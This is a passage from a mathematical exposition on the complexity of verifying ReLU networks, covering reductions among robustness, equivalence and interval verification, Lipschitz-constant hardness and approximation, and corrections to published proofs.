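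Now take an instance of local classification robustness with ε > 0. One more hidden layer measures by how much the other classes exceed j:

β(x) = Σᵢ max(0, N(x)ᵢ − N(x)ⱼ).

Class j is a top class throughout the ball exactly if β is 0 there. Output robustness with δ = 0 is a weaker condition, since it only requires β to be constant on the ball, and the constant could be positive. For example, if N always outputs (0, 1) and j = 1, then β is 1 everywhere, so it is robust with δ = 0 even though class 1 is never a top class.

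Wurm adds an output that detects a positive constant. Let f(x) = Σₖ |xₖ − x̄ₖ|, which two ReLU nodes per input can compute, and let

g(x) = max(0, β(x) − f(x)).

If β is a constant c > 0 on the ball, then g equals c at x̄ and is smaller everywhere else, so g is not constant. If β is 0 on the ball, g is 0 too. The network with outputs β and g is therefore output-robust for δ = 0 if and only if j is a top class throughout the ball.

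For a pure ReLU network, one could run N at x̄ and check that β(x̄) = 0. Wurm's construction also works for networks that contain other activation functions, including some whose values a Turing machine cannot compute exactly.

A similar device covers the variant in which some class has to stay on top throughout the ball but the instance doesn't name it. One can reduce this variant to the original by trying every j. For the converse, Wurm chooses a positive r < ε and builds a network with the outputs

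- 0,
- min(1, β(x)) − (2/r)·max(0, x₁ − x̄₁),
- min(1, β(x)) − (2/r)·max(0, x̄₁ − x₁).

Moving from x̄ by r along the first coordinate makes the second output at most −1 in one direction and the third output at most −1 in the other. Therefore, only the constant output 0 can be largest on the whole ball. This happens if and only if β is 0 on the ball, because wherever β(x) > 0, at least one of the two subtracted terms is 0 and the output containing that term is positive.

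### From output robustness to interval verification

The last reduction places two copies of N side by side in a network with 2d inputs. The input inequalities set the first copy's input equal to x̄ and keep the second copy's input x within ε of it. The output inequalities are

−δ ≤ N(x̄)ᵢ − N(x)ᵢ ≤ δ, for each output coordinate i.

Interval verification of the doubled network is then the same question as local output robustness of N.

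Deleting the equations that fix the first copy's input gives the two-copy form of global robustness. Each inequality −ε ≤ xₖ − x̄ₖ ≤ ε then relates two unknowns, so a tool that accepts only a separate interval for each input cannot handle this form directly.

The local question doesn't need the second copy if all nodes are ReLU nodes, because an algorithm can compute N(x̄) once and write the result into the output inequalities. For the example network from the earlier sections with x̄ = (0, 1/2), ε = 1/4 and δ = 1/2, N(x̄) = 0. The question is then whether −1/2 ≤ N(x) ≤ 1/2 whenever −1/4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1/4 and 1/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3/4.

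### The cycle

The reductions form a chain from global robustness to equivalence, local classification robustness, local output robustness and interval verification, with each problem reducing to the next. The 3-SAT network makes global robustness coNP-hard, so every later problem is also coNP-hard. Since interval verification is in coNP, every earlier problem is too, and all five are coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Reachability is NP-complete, since the 3-SAT network can output n, the number of clauses, exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

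The global question is thus in the same complexity class as the local one, even though its instance has twice the inputs and two copies of the network. The additional "for all x̄" combines with "for all x" into a single universal quantifier over the longer vector (x̄, x). Problems move to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when "for all" and "there exists" alternate, and this problem has no such alternation.

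coNP-completeness also gives a reduction from interval verification back to global robustness, which closes the cycle. Interval verification, like every coNP problem, reduces to unsatisfiability, and the 3-SAT network construction reduces unsatisfiability to global robustness. However, the resulting network has no recognisable relation to the original one.

For ReLU networks, there is a more direct reduction in the other direction. Suppose first that A describes a box with lₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ uₖ. Replacing each input by lₖ + max(0, xₖ − lₖ) − max(0, xₖ − uₖ) forces it into its interval, and a final layer can add up the amounts by which the output violates the bounds in B. The new network is 0 everywhere if and only if the interval property holds.

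For other lists A that some input satisfies, let v(x) be the total amount by which N(x) exceeds the bounds in B, let u(x) be the total amount by which x exceeds those in A, and consider

max(0, v(x) − K·u(x)).

Hoffman's 1952 theorem bounds the distance from x to the nearest input satisfying A by a constant times u(x). If the interval property holds, v is 0 at that nearest input and grows at a bounded rate from there to x, so a large enough K, still of polynomial length, makes the expression 0 everywhere. If the property fails at some x, then u(x) = 0 and v(x) > 0, so the expression is positive there.

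Apart from one run of both networks, checking equivalence is the special case δ = 0 of checking global robustness. N₁ and N₂ are equivalent exactly if their difference D = N₁ − N₂ is constant and D(0) = 0. D is constant exactly if it is globally robust for δ = 0 and any ε > 0, and running both networks on the input 0 gives D(0).

### The first hardness proofs

Reachability was proved hard well before the other problems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in an appendix to *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete. The paper introduces a solver that extends the simplex method for linear programs to ReLU constraints. They applied it to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU nodes, from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other properties, they proved that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course, and that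 small perturbations of certain inputs do not change the advice.

The appendix gives a reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable a has an input xₐ between 0 and 1. The literal a has the value xₐ, and its negation has the value 1 − xₐ. A clause whose literal values add up to s has the value 1 − max(0, 1 − s), and the output is the sum of the n clause values. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is n if and only if the assignment satisfies the formula.

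To exclude other inputs, Katz and colleagues compute max(0, ε − xₐ) + max(0, xₐ − 1 + ε) for a small ε and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. They state that this holds only if xₐ is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that for ε ≤ 1/2 it holds for every xₐ between 0 and 1, so the requirement excludes none of these inputs. At the input (1/2, …, 1/2), every literal has the value 1/2, every clause has s = 3/2 and hence the value 1, and the output is n. The constructed instance is therefore a yes-instance for every formula, satisfiable or not.

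Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in 2021 by requiring |xₐ − 1/2| − 1/2 = 0 instead, which is true only for xₐ = 0 and xₐ = 1. They note that an extended version of the Reluplex paper repairs the proof differently, but its membership proof still lacks a bound on the length of the guessed input.

They also found a much simpler hard case, with a single hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with k variables and inputs between 0 and 1, let

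R(x) = Σₐ |xₐ − 1/2| − Σ_C max(0, 1 − s_C(x)),

where s_C(x) is the sum of the literal values in clause C. Each absolute value takes two ReLU nodes and each clause takes one, so there are 2k + n hidden nodes. The first sum is at most k/2 and reaches this value only if every xₐ is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and at such an input it is 0 exactly if every clause is satisfied. The output k/2 is therefore reachable exactly if the formula is satisfiable.

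These problems stay hard under other restrictions too. Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability is NP-hard even if all weights and biases come from {−c, 0, d}, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d. Froese and colleagues show that verification with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard for every input set that contains an open set, so the hardness doesn't depend on a specially chosen input region. Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness for networks with four inputs and at most four nodes in each hidden layer, so the difficulty must come from depth. Wurm's *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (2023) extends NP-completeness to all piecewise linear activation functions with rational coefficients, except linear ones.

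### Networks of identity nodes

If every node outputs its weighted sum unchanged, all the problems in this section are in P. Wurm proves this by writing a violation as one of a small number of linear programs. Such a network has no activation pattern to guess, because multiplying out its layers gives a single affine function N(x) = Wx + c. The matrix W and the vector c have polynomial length, and each problem becomes a routine calculation:

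| Problem | Method for N(x) = Wx + c |
|---|---|
| Reachability | solve one linear program |
| Interval verification | maximise over A once for each inequality in B |
| Equivalence | compare the two matrices and the two vectors |
| Local classification robustness | check N(x̄)ᵢ − N(x̄)ⱼ + ε·Σₖ \|Wᵢₖ − Wⱼₖ\| ≤ 0 for each i |
| Local and global output robustness | check ε·Σₖ \|Wᵢₖ\| ≤ δ for each i |

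Local and global output robustness share a row because the output difference of an affine network, N(x) − N(x̄) = W(x − x̄), depends only on the difference between the inputs. An affine network that is robust around one input is therefore equally robust around every other. When both nodes are active, the example network computes −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, and the robustness condition for this affine function is 4ε ≤ δ at every x̄. In a network with ReLU nodes, W depends on the linear region, so robustness can differ between inputs.

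The argument works only for constant weights. In the 2026 paper, Wurm lets each weight vary within an interval, as it might after a memory fault or on analog hardware, and asks whether some choice of weights and input puts the output in a given region. This problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for identity nodes. Two consecutive weights p and q turn an input x into pqx, so the constraints contain products of unknowns and linear programming no longer applies. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when the interval widths shrink as an inverse polynomial in the length of the instance.

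### Equal class, unequal running time

A reduction preserves the complexity class even if it makes the instance several times larger, but a constant factor in size matters a great deal when the algorithms take exponential time. Doubling the network squares the number of conceivable activation patterns, from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰ for a collision avoidance network with 300 nodes.

Following Wurm's chain of reductions step by step makes the network even larger. The example network has two inputs and two hidden nodes in one layer. Reducing its global robustness to equivalence gives 14 hidden nodes in three layers. The step to classification robustness adds no hidden nodes, the step to output robustness brings the number to 31 in five layers, and the final doubling gives 62 hidden nodes and eight inputs. Writing global robustness directly as interval verification takes only four hidden nodes in one layer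 and four inputs.

Adding layers can even turn a problem in P into a coNP-hard one. With one hidden layer, interval verification is coNP-complete but equivalence is in P, so a polynomial-time reduction from interval verification to equivalence must add layers unless P = NP.

Small balls also make the local problems easier, because a node whose weighted sum keeps the same sign throughout the ball behaves like an identity node or a constant 0, and only the remaining nodes require a guess. Katz and colleagues mention earlier methods that used only regions where no node can change state, which makes the problem a linear program. The ball around (0, 1/2) with ε = 1/4 is such a region for the example network, since both hidden nodes stay inactive there. Over the whole input space, every node in the first hidden layer with a nonzero incoming weight is active for some inputs and inactive for others,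 so none of these nodes can be excluded from the search at the start.

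## The exact global Lipschitz constant

Global robustness limits the output difference between inputs that lie within one chosen distance ε of each other. The Lipschitz constant limits it at every distance. It is the smallest L for which

d(N(x), N(x̄)) ≤ L·d(x, x̄) for all inputs x and x̄.

The decision problem is whether the global Lipschitz constant of a given network N is at most a given rational number L ≥ 0. Like global robustness, it is coNP-complete. But its certificates are simpler, because if the bound is violated, it is violated within some single linear region, and one copy of the network is enough to check this.

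### Where the radius matters

Wurm defines a Lipschitz condition at a single input x̄, which requires d(N(x), N(x̄)) ≤ L·d(x, x̄) for every x within ε of x̄. The global version requires this at every x̄. Its definition still includes ε, but every positive ε gives the same condition.

To see why, suppose the inequality holds for all pairs within ε of each other, and take two inputs x and x̄ that are further apart. Divide the line segment between them into k equal steps, each of length at most ε. The output changes by at most L·d(x, x̄)/k over each step, so by the triangle inequality it changes by at most L·d(x, x̄) between x and x̄.

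This argument fails for the anchored version because most of the steps do not start or end at x̄. Consider the network with one input

N(x) = max(0, 10x − 10) − max(0, 10x − 11),

which is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 1.1 and stays there. Anchored at x̄ = 0, it satisfies the condition with L = 0 for ε ≤ 1. For ε ≥ 1.1 the smallest possible L is 10/11, the ratio at x = 1.1. The global constant is 10, the slope of the short rise, and no choice of ε reveals it from x̄ = 0. Wurm gives a more extreme example that no network can compute, the function that equals x at rational numbers and 0 at irrational ones. Anchored at 0 it satisfies the condition with L = 1 for every ε, yet it has no finite Lipschitz constant on any interval around 0.

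### The steepest linear region

For a network with one output, the constant depends only on the gradients of its affine pieces. On a linear region where N(x) = a·x + b, moving the input by a vector h changes the output by a·h. The dual norm of a is the largest value of |a·v| over all vectors v of length 1, so it measures the fastest possible change per unit of input distance. It depends on how we measure the input:

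- for d₁, it is the largest |aᵢ|, since the best move changes only one coordinate;
- for d₂, it is the Euclidean length of a;
- for d∞, it is the sum of all |aᵢ|, since every coordinate can move by the full distance at once.

Froese and colleagues give an elementary proof of the well-known lemma that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm of a gradient over all full-dimensional linear regions. Let A be this largest value. A region is full-dimensional if it contains a small ball.

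The constant is at least A. Take a region whose gradient a has dual norm A, a point x in its interior, and a vector v of length 1 with a·v = A. For small t > 0, the point x + tv is still in the region, so the inputs x and x + tv are at distance t and their outputs differ by tA.

The constant is also at most A. For any two inputs x and y, let h = y − x. The segment from x to y passes through finitely many regions, so we can cut it at parameters 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tₖ = 1 such that each piece lies in one full-dimensional region or on its boundary. If aⱼ is the gradient for piece j, the output changes there by (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁)·aⱼ·h, which is at most (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁)·A·d(x, y) in absolute value. The lengths tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁ add up to 1, so the total change is at most A·d(x, y).

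For the example network N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂), the four regions give:

| Active nodes | Gradient | Dual norm for d₁ | for d₂ | for d∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | (1, 1) | 1 | √2 | 2 |
| second | (−2, 2) | 2 | √8 | 4 |
| both | (−1, 3) | 3 | √10 | 4 |

The Lipschitz constants are therefore 3, √10 ≈ 3.16 and 4. Moving in the direction of the gradient attains the value for d₂. From (3, 0) to (2.9, 0.3), the output rises from −4 to −3 over a distance of √0.1, a ratio of √10.

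The lemma has to exclude regions with empty interior. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, use the function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals x everywhere and so has Lipschitz constant 1. At x = 0 both maxima are inactive, and dropping them leaves 2x, which has slope 2. PyTorch returns this wrong derivative because it sets the derivative of the ReLU at 0 to 0. One can write the term 2x using ReLU nodes with a breakpoint elsewhere, for instance through x = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, −x − 1) − 1. The resulting network has an activation pattern with slope 2, but this pattern occurs only at x = 0.

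Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors cannot occur in networks in general position. A network with d inputs is in general position if, for every set of k nodes, the points where all k nodes have weighted sum 0 form finitely many pieces of dimension d − k, and there are no such points if k > d. The example is not in general position, because it has one input and two of its nodes have weighted sum 0 at the same point. Such networks have measure zero among all choices of weights, but a worst-case algorithm has to handle them too.

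Jordan and Dimakis also extend the lemma to several outputs and to any input and output norms. Each region then has a matrix W instead of a gradient, and the constant is the largest factor by which any of these matrices can stretch a vector. If d∞ measures both inputs and outputs, the factor for W is the largest sum of absolute values in a row. For d₁ it is the largest such sum in a column, and for d₂ it is the largest singular value.

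### A certificate with one activation pattern

By the lemma, a network violates the bound L if and only if the gradient on some full-dimensional region has dual norm above L. The activation pattern of such a region is a short certificate that a verifier can check in three steps.

First, we multiply out the layers under the pattern to write the weighted sum z_v of each node, and the output, as affine functions of the input with coefficients of polynomial length.

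The second step is to test whether the region is full-dimensional. If the weighted sum z_v of a node is constant, it must be positive for an active node and at most 0 for an inactive one. For the other nodes, one solves a linear program that maximises t subject to t ≤ 1, z_v(x) ≥ t for each active node and z_v(x) ≤ −t for each inactive node. If the maximum is positive, some point satisfies all the sign conditions strictly, so a small ball around it belongs to the region. Conversely, if the region is full-dimensional, a non-constant z_v cannot be 0 at an interior point, since it would take both signs nearby, so the maximum is positive.

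Third, we compute the gradient a and compare its dual norm with L. For d₁ and d∞ this takes only additions and comparisons. For d₂ we check whether a₁² + … + a_d² > L², which avoids the square root.

Deciding whether the constant is at most L is therefore in coNP for d₁, d₂ and d∞. With several outputs and d₂, the last step checks whether L²I − WᵀW has a negative eigenvalue, which a form of Gaussian elimination can decide in polynomial time.

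The coNP proof for global robustness does not cover d₂, but d₂ poses no difficulty here. In the Lipschitz problem, the pattern determines the gradient, so the squares involve only known numbers, not the unknown inputs.

The anchored problem is closer to robustness in this respect, because the distance to x̄ remains unknown. Wurm's membership proof for it covers d₁ and d∞. For d∞, we can add a variable s with s ≤ ε and −s ≤ xₖ − x̄ₖ ≤ s for every k, and then look for a violation N(x)ᵢ − N(x̄)ᵢ > L·s or N(x̄)ᵢ − N(x)ᵢ > L·s. These constraints are all linear once we guess the activation pattern of x.

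For d₁ and d∞, the exact constant is a rational number of polynomial length, so binary search finds it, as it does the smallest δ for global robustness. For d₂, the constant may be irrational, like √10 in the example, but if the network has one output, the same search finds the constant's square.

### Lipschitz bounds and robustness

A Lipschitz bound L immediately gives global robustness with δ = Lε for every ε. The converse fails. Let

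N(x) = max(0, 1000x) − max(0, 1000x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1/1000 and is constant elsewhere. No two outputs differ by more than 1, so N is globally robust for ε = 1/10 and δ = 1. A Lipschitz bound of δ/ε = 10 would be wrong, because the constant is 1000. In the other direction, the correct constant guarantees only δ = 100 for ε = 1/10, a hundred times more than necessary.

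The smallest δ for this network is min(1, 1000ε). For ε up to 1/1000, this equals Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. For larger ε, the Lipschitz bound is loose. Every ReLU network has such an initial range. If ε is so small that each full-dimensional region contains two points at distance ε along its steepest direction, then the largest output difference at that distance is exactly Lε.

An algorithm can find a small enough ε without enumerating the regions. The second step of the certificate check describes each region by inequalities of polynomial length, so every full-dimensional region contains a ball of radius at least 2⁻ᵖ, for some p polynomial in the instance length. With ε = 2⁻ᵖ, the Lipschitz constant is at most L if and only if N is globally robust for ε and δ = Lε. The Lipschitz question is thus a special case of global robustness, although the required ε may be far too small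 to matter in any application.

This also supplies a missing step in Wurm's remark, in the 2026 paper, that individual fairness is a Lipschitz condition and "therefore an instance" of global robustness. A robustness guarantee implies fairness in this sense if ε is sufficiently small, but would not at an ordinary value of ε.

### Hardness with one hidden layer

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, gave the first hardness proof, for d₂ and networks with a single hidden layer and no biases. They start from a known NP-hard optimisation problem. Given vectors h₁, …, hᵣ with n coordinates, one has to choose numbers σ₁, …, σₙ between 0 and 1 that maximise

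(h₁·σ)² + … + (hᵣ·σ)².

This function is convex, so it attains its maximum at a corner of the cube, where every σₖ is 0 or 1. Such a corner looks like an activation pattern, and the reduction builds a network for which it is one. The network has r inputs and n hidden nodes. Node k uses the k-th coordinates of the vectors as its weights, and the output adds up all the nodes:

f(x) = Σₖ max(0, (h₁)ₖ·x₁ + … + (hᵣ)ₖ·xᵣ).

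Set σₖ = 1 if node k is active and σₖ = 0 otherwise. The coefficient of xᵢ is then the sum of (hᵢ)ₖ over the active nodes, which is hᵢ·σ. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the function to be maximised.

The reduction also works only if every pattern occurs on a full-dimensional region. Scaman and Virmaux ensure this by requiring the matrix Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ to have full rank. The weighted sums of the n nodes can then take any combination of real values, and therefore any combination of signs, so the square of the Lipschitz constant is the maximum of the optimisation problem.

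#### The largest cut of a graph

One example of the construction uses the problem of finding the largest cut in a graph, which is NP-hard. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Each edge between vertices u and v gives a vector with 1 in position u, −1 in position v and 0 elsewhere. The product of this vector with σ is σ_u − σ_v, whose square is 1 if the edge joins different groups and 0 otherwise. The sum of these squares over all edges is the size of the cut.

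The network has one input for each edge and one hidden node for each vertex. For a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3 it computes

f = max(0, x₁₂ + x₁₃) + max(0, −x₁₂ + x₂₃) + max(0, −x₁₃ − x₂₃).

If only the first node is active, the gradient is (1, 1, 0). Its squared length is 2, the number of edges between vertex 1 and the other two vertices. If the first two nodes are active, the gradient is (0, 1, 1), and its squared length is again 2. No cut of a triangle contains all three edges, so the Lipschitz constant for d₂ is √2.

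The vectors in this example do not meet the full-rank condition, because the three weighted sums always add up to 0. However, for any connected graph, the weighted sums can take all combinations of values that add up to 0, so every pattern with at least one active and one inactive node occurs on a full-dimensional region. The two missing patterns do not matter, because they put all vertices in the same group and cut no edges.

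A connected graph has no cut with more than c edges exactly if the constant is at most ℓ, where ℓ is any rational number with c ≤ ℓ² < c + 1. Deciding whether the constant is at most a given ℓ is therefore coNP-hard.

The same network also works for d∞, where the dual norm is the sum of the values |σ_u − σ_v|. This sum is the number of edges in the cut, so the Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest cut, which is 2 for the triangle. The network does not work for d₁, because the dual norm is then the largest |σ_u − σ_v| and the constant is 1 for every connected graph with at least one edge. Froese and colleagues prove hardness with one hidden layer for d₁ and all other p-norms by a reduction from a clique problem.

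### The gap in the 3-SAT reduction

Wurm's 2024 paper proves the d∞ case separately, reusing the network M that counts the satisfied clauses of a 3-SAT formula. The reduction maps a formula with n clauses to the question of whether M satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 2n − 1. It uses the same L for the global constant and for the version anchored at the centre c = (1/2, …, 1/2) with ε = 1/2.

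The threshold 2n − 1 comes from comparing the output at the centre of the cube with the output at its corners. The output is 0 at the centre, which is at distance 1/2 from every corner. If an assignment satisfies all n clauses, the ratio of output difference to distance at the corresponding corner is n/(1/2) = 2n, which exceeds 2n − 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this ratio is at most 2(n − 1) at every corner, which is below 2n − 1.

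The proof then has to exclude larger ratios at other inputs. Wurm argues that the output grows linearly from the centre to the boundary of the cube, because the ReLU nodes have their breakpoints only at the centre and on the boundary. This is true for the nodes that compute the literal values, but not for those that compute the clause values. The value of a clause is the sum of its three literal values, capped at 1. Along the line from the centre to a corner, all true literals have the same value t, which rises from 0 to 1. The value of a clause with three true literals reaches 1 at t = 1/3, and until then it grows three times as fast as the value of a clause with one true literal.

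The unsatisfiable formula with all eight clauses over three variables shows the effect, with n = 8 and a threshold of 15. On the line from the centre to any corner, three clauses have one true literal, three have two, one has three, and one has none. For t ≤ 1/3, the output at distance t/2 from the centre is 3t + 3·2t + 3t = 12t, which gives a ratio of 24. This exceeds 15, so the network violates the Lipschitz condition even though the formula is unsatisfiable, and the reduction gives the wrong answer.

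The reduction gives the wrong answer for every unsatisfiable formula with three literals per clause. Such a formula with n clauses contains 3n literals, counting repetitions. Each literal is true under either a given assignment or its opposite, so one of the two assignments makes at least 3n/2 literals true. Close to the centre, no clause has reached its limit, so in the direction of that assignment the output is at least (3n/2)·t at distance t/2. The ratio is therefore at least 3n, which is always larger than 2n − 1. Every instance the reduction constructs thus violates the Lipschitz condition, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

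The proof for global robustness does not have this problem, because it compares only output values, which the cutoff at 1 bounds. Wurm's 2026 paper still uses clause sums cut off at 1, but its arguments about this network also rely only on output values, not slopes.

### Replacing the sum by a maximum

The reduction works if each clause outputs the largest of its three literal values instead of their sum capped at 1. At a corner of the cube, a clause still has the value 1 if it contains a true literal and 0 otherwise. Between the centre and the boundary, however, the value of a clause with three true literals now grows no faster than that of a clause with one.

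The new network, M′, needs one more hidden layer than M to compute the maximum. If α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the literal values, the second hidden layer provides m = α₁ + max(0, α₂ − α₁), the maximum of the first two, and the third provides m + max(0, α₃ − m). Because all these values are at least 0, a single ReLU node can pass each of α₁, α₃ and m on to the next layer. With k variables, M′ has 4k + 5n hidden nodes in three layers, compared with 4k + 2n in two layers for M.

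If the formula is satisfiable, M′ is n at a satisfying corner and 0 at the centre, so the ratio is 2n.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the gradient lemma bounds the ratio for all pairs of inputs. Let z be an interior point of a full-dimensional region such that no coordinate of z equals 1/2 and M′ is differentiable at z. Near z, each clause is either constant or equal to a single literal value, up to ties between literals with the same value and gradient. Each literal value depends on one variable and has slope 2, −2 or 0, so each clause contributes at most 2 to the dual norm for d∞.

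As in the proof for global robustness, rounding z gives a truth assignment that leaves some clause unsatisfied, and all three literals of that clause have the value 0 at z. They remain 0 near z, because small changes do not move any coordinate across 1/2, so the clause contributes nothing to the gradient of M′ there. The gradient therefore has dual norm at most 2(n − 1) on every region, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 2(n − 1).

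So the Lipschitz constant of M′ is 2n if the formula is satisfiable and at most 2(n − 1) if it is not. The original threshold L = 2n − 1 separates the two cases. It also works for the anchored version at the centre with ε = 1/2, since the satisfying corner lies within that distance of the centre and the global bound covers the unsatisfiable case.

For the eight-clause formula, the two networks behave as follows on the line from the centre to a corner:

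| Literal value t | Distance from centre | Output of M | Ratio | Output of M′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/12 | 2 | 24 | 7/6 | 14 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 4 | 24 | 7/3 | 14 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 5.5 | 22 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 14 |

M′ now grows linearly, as the printed proof assumed, and its ratio of 14 is below the threshold of 15.

### The case L = 0

The theorem for the global constant would still hold without the repair. It follows from the proofs for one hidden layer, and also from a short argument with the threshold L = 0. A network has Lipschitz constant 0 exactly if it is constant, and the earlier network g = max(0, M − (n − 1)) is constant exactly if the formula is unsatisfiable. This argument works for every distance on the inputs, because the choice of distance does not affect whether a network is constant.

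It also settles whether the anchored problem is coNP-complete for d₁, which Wurm's 2024 paper leaves open. Take the network g, the centre of the cube as x̄, L = 0 and ε = k/2, where k is the number of variables in the formula and k/2 is the d₁ distance from the centre to a corner. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is constant and the condition holds. If it is satisfiable, g is 0 at the centre and 1 at a satisfying corner within distance ε, so the condition fails. The anchored problem for d₁ is therefore coNP-hard, and by Wurm's membership proof it is coNP-complete. Multiplying g by a number larger than Lk/2 gives the same result for a fixed L > 0, because the ratio at the satisfying corner then exceeds L.

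## Approximating the Lipschitz constant, and the case of convex networks

A Lipschitz bound that is twice the exact value may still give a useful robustness guarantee. An algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant L within a factor α ≥ 1 if, for every network, it returns a number L̂ with L ≤ L̂ ≤ αL. For networks with two or more hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves this for any α unless P = NP. The proof depends on positive and negative terms that cancel. Convex networks have no negative output weights, and how well their constant can be approximated in polynomial time depends on how we measure distance.

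### Independent sets

Jordan and Dimakis gave the first result of this kind, for d₁ and d∞. They start from the problem of finding the largest independent set in a graph, that is, the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them.

Their network has one input xᵢ for each of the n vertices. A value near 1 puts vertex i into the set and a value near −1 leaves it out. The first hidden layer limits each input to the range from −1 to 1 with

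ψ(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1.

The second hidden layer has one node for each vertex. Let deg(i) be the number of neighbours of vertex i, and let ε be a small positive number. The weighted sum of node i and the output of the network are

zᵢ(x) = ψ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ ψ(xⱼ) − (deg(i) + 1 − ε), with j ranging over the neighbours of i,

h(x) = Σᵢ max(0, zᵢ(x)) / (deg(i) + 1).

Each of the deg(i) + 1 ψ terms in zᵢ contributes at most 1, so node i is active only if xᵢ > 1 − ε and every neighbour j has xⱼ < −1 + ε. Two adjacent vertices cannot both meet this condition, so the active nodes form an independent set.

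Each active node adds deg(i) + 1 entries to the gradient, each of size 1/(deg(i) + 1) or 0. These entries never cancel, because they are only positive for an input near 1 and only negative for an input near −1. The dual norm for d∞ is the sum of absolute values, so each active node contributes at most 1, and exactly 1 if none of its inputs is outside the limits of ψ. The Lipschitz constant of h is therefore the size of the largest independent set.

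For a path on vertices 1, 2 and 3, with ε = 1/2, the input (0.9, −0.9, 0.9) activates the nodes for the two end vertices. The gradient there is (1/2, −1, 1/2), and its dual norm is 2, the size of the largest independent set, {1, 3}.

Under d₁, the dual norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so the count has to appear in a single coordinate. Jordan and Dimakis add an input that feeds into every zᵢ with weight deg(i) + 1. After rescaling, the derivative with respect to this input is half the number of active nodes.

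For every c > 0, it is hard to approximate the size of the largest independent set within a factor of n^(1−c), and the same now holds for the Lipschitz constant. Since the Lipschitz constant of h lies between 1 and n, always answering n achieves a factor of n. Jordan and Dimakis assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but P ≠ NP is enough, because Zuckerman proved the underlying graph theorem under that weaker assumption in 2006.

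In this bound, n is the number of inputs. Jordan and Dimakis also describe n as the encoding size of the network, which overstates the result. The network needs a weight for each end of each edge in the graph, which can have about n²/2 edges, so the proof gives a factor of only about √N in terms of the encoding size N.

### Zero or positive

A shorter argument gives a much stronger result. If L ≤ L̂ ≤ αL, then L̂ = 0 exactly when L = 0. Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor, however large, is therefore enough to decide whether the network is constant.

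Froese and colleagues apply this to networks with two hidden layers. They start from networks f with one hidden layer and no biases, for which it is NP-hard to decide whether f is positive anywhere, and add a ReLU node on top. The new network max(0, f) is 0 at the origin, so it is constant exactly when f is never positive.

We can also build such a network from Sälzer and Lange's function

R(x) = Σₐ |xₐ − 1/2| − Σ_C max(0, 1 − s_C(x)).

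Suppose the 3-SAT formula has k variables and n clauses, with three different variables in each clause. On the cube where all inputs lie between 0 and 1, R reaches k/2 if the formula is satisfiable and is at most k/2 − 1 otherwise. To prove the bound for an unsatisfiable formula, let tₐ be the distance from xₐ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so that the first sum is k/2 − Σₐ tₐ. Rounding every xₐ gives an assignment that leaves some clause C unsatisfied, and s_C(x) is then the sum of the tₐ for the three variables in C. This clause subtracts at least another 1 − s_C(x), so R is at least 1 below k/2.

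Inputs outside the cube need a penalty,

P(x) = (n + 1)·Σₐ (max(0, −xₐ) + max(0, xₐ − 1)).

Moving one coordinate by a distance t changes R by at most (n + 1)·t, so leaving the cube never increases R − P. Now let

G(x) = max(0, R(x) − P(x) − k/2 + 1).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, G is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If it is satisfiable, G is 1 at a satisfying assignment and 0 at the centre of the cube, so its Lipschitz constant for d∞ is at least 2. G has 4k + n + 1 hidden nodes in two layers.

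The problem stays hard even if we know in advance that the constant is at least 1, so the hardness does not come only from the special role of 0 in a multiplicative guarantee. We add an input x₀ and consider the network x₀ + K·G(x). Its constant is 1 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2K if it is satisfiable. K can be as large as 2ᴺ, where N is the length of the rest of the description, since this adds only about N binary digits. It is therefore hard to approximate the constant even within a factor exponential in the size of the network, or within any fixed additive error.

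The argument needs two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the network is constant, so using an approximation of the Lipschitz constant to decide this would not solve a hard problem.

### One input and many layers

A deep network can have exponentially many linear regions even with a single input. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, use this to encode MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible when each clause has two literals.

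Their building block is the tent function

τ(x) = max(0, 2x) − 2·max(0, 2x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Let Tₖ be the result of applying τ k times, with T₀(x) = x. Each application folds the interval once more, so Tₙ has 2ⁿ linear pieces with slopes ±2ⁿ. For a formula with n variables, Li and colleagues divide [0, 1] into 2ⁿ equal intervals, one for each truth assignment, and represent variable k by

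Sₖ(x) = Tₖ(max(0, 2·Tₙ₋ₖ(x) − 1)).

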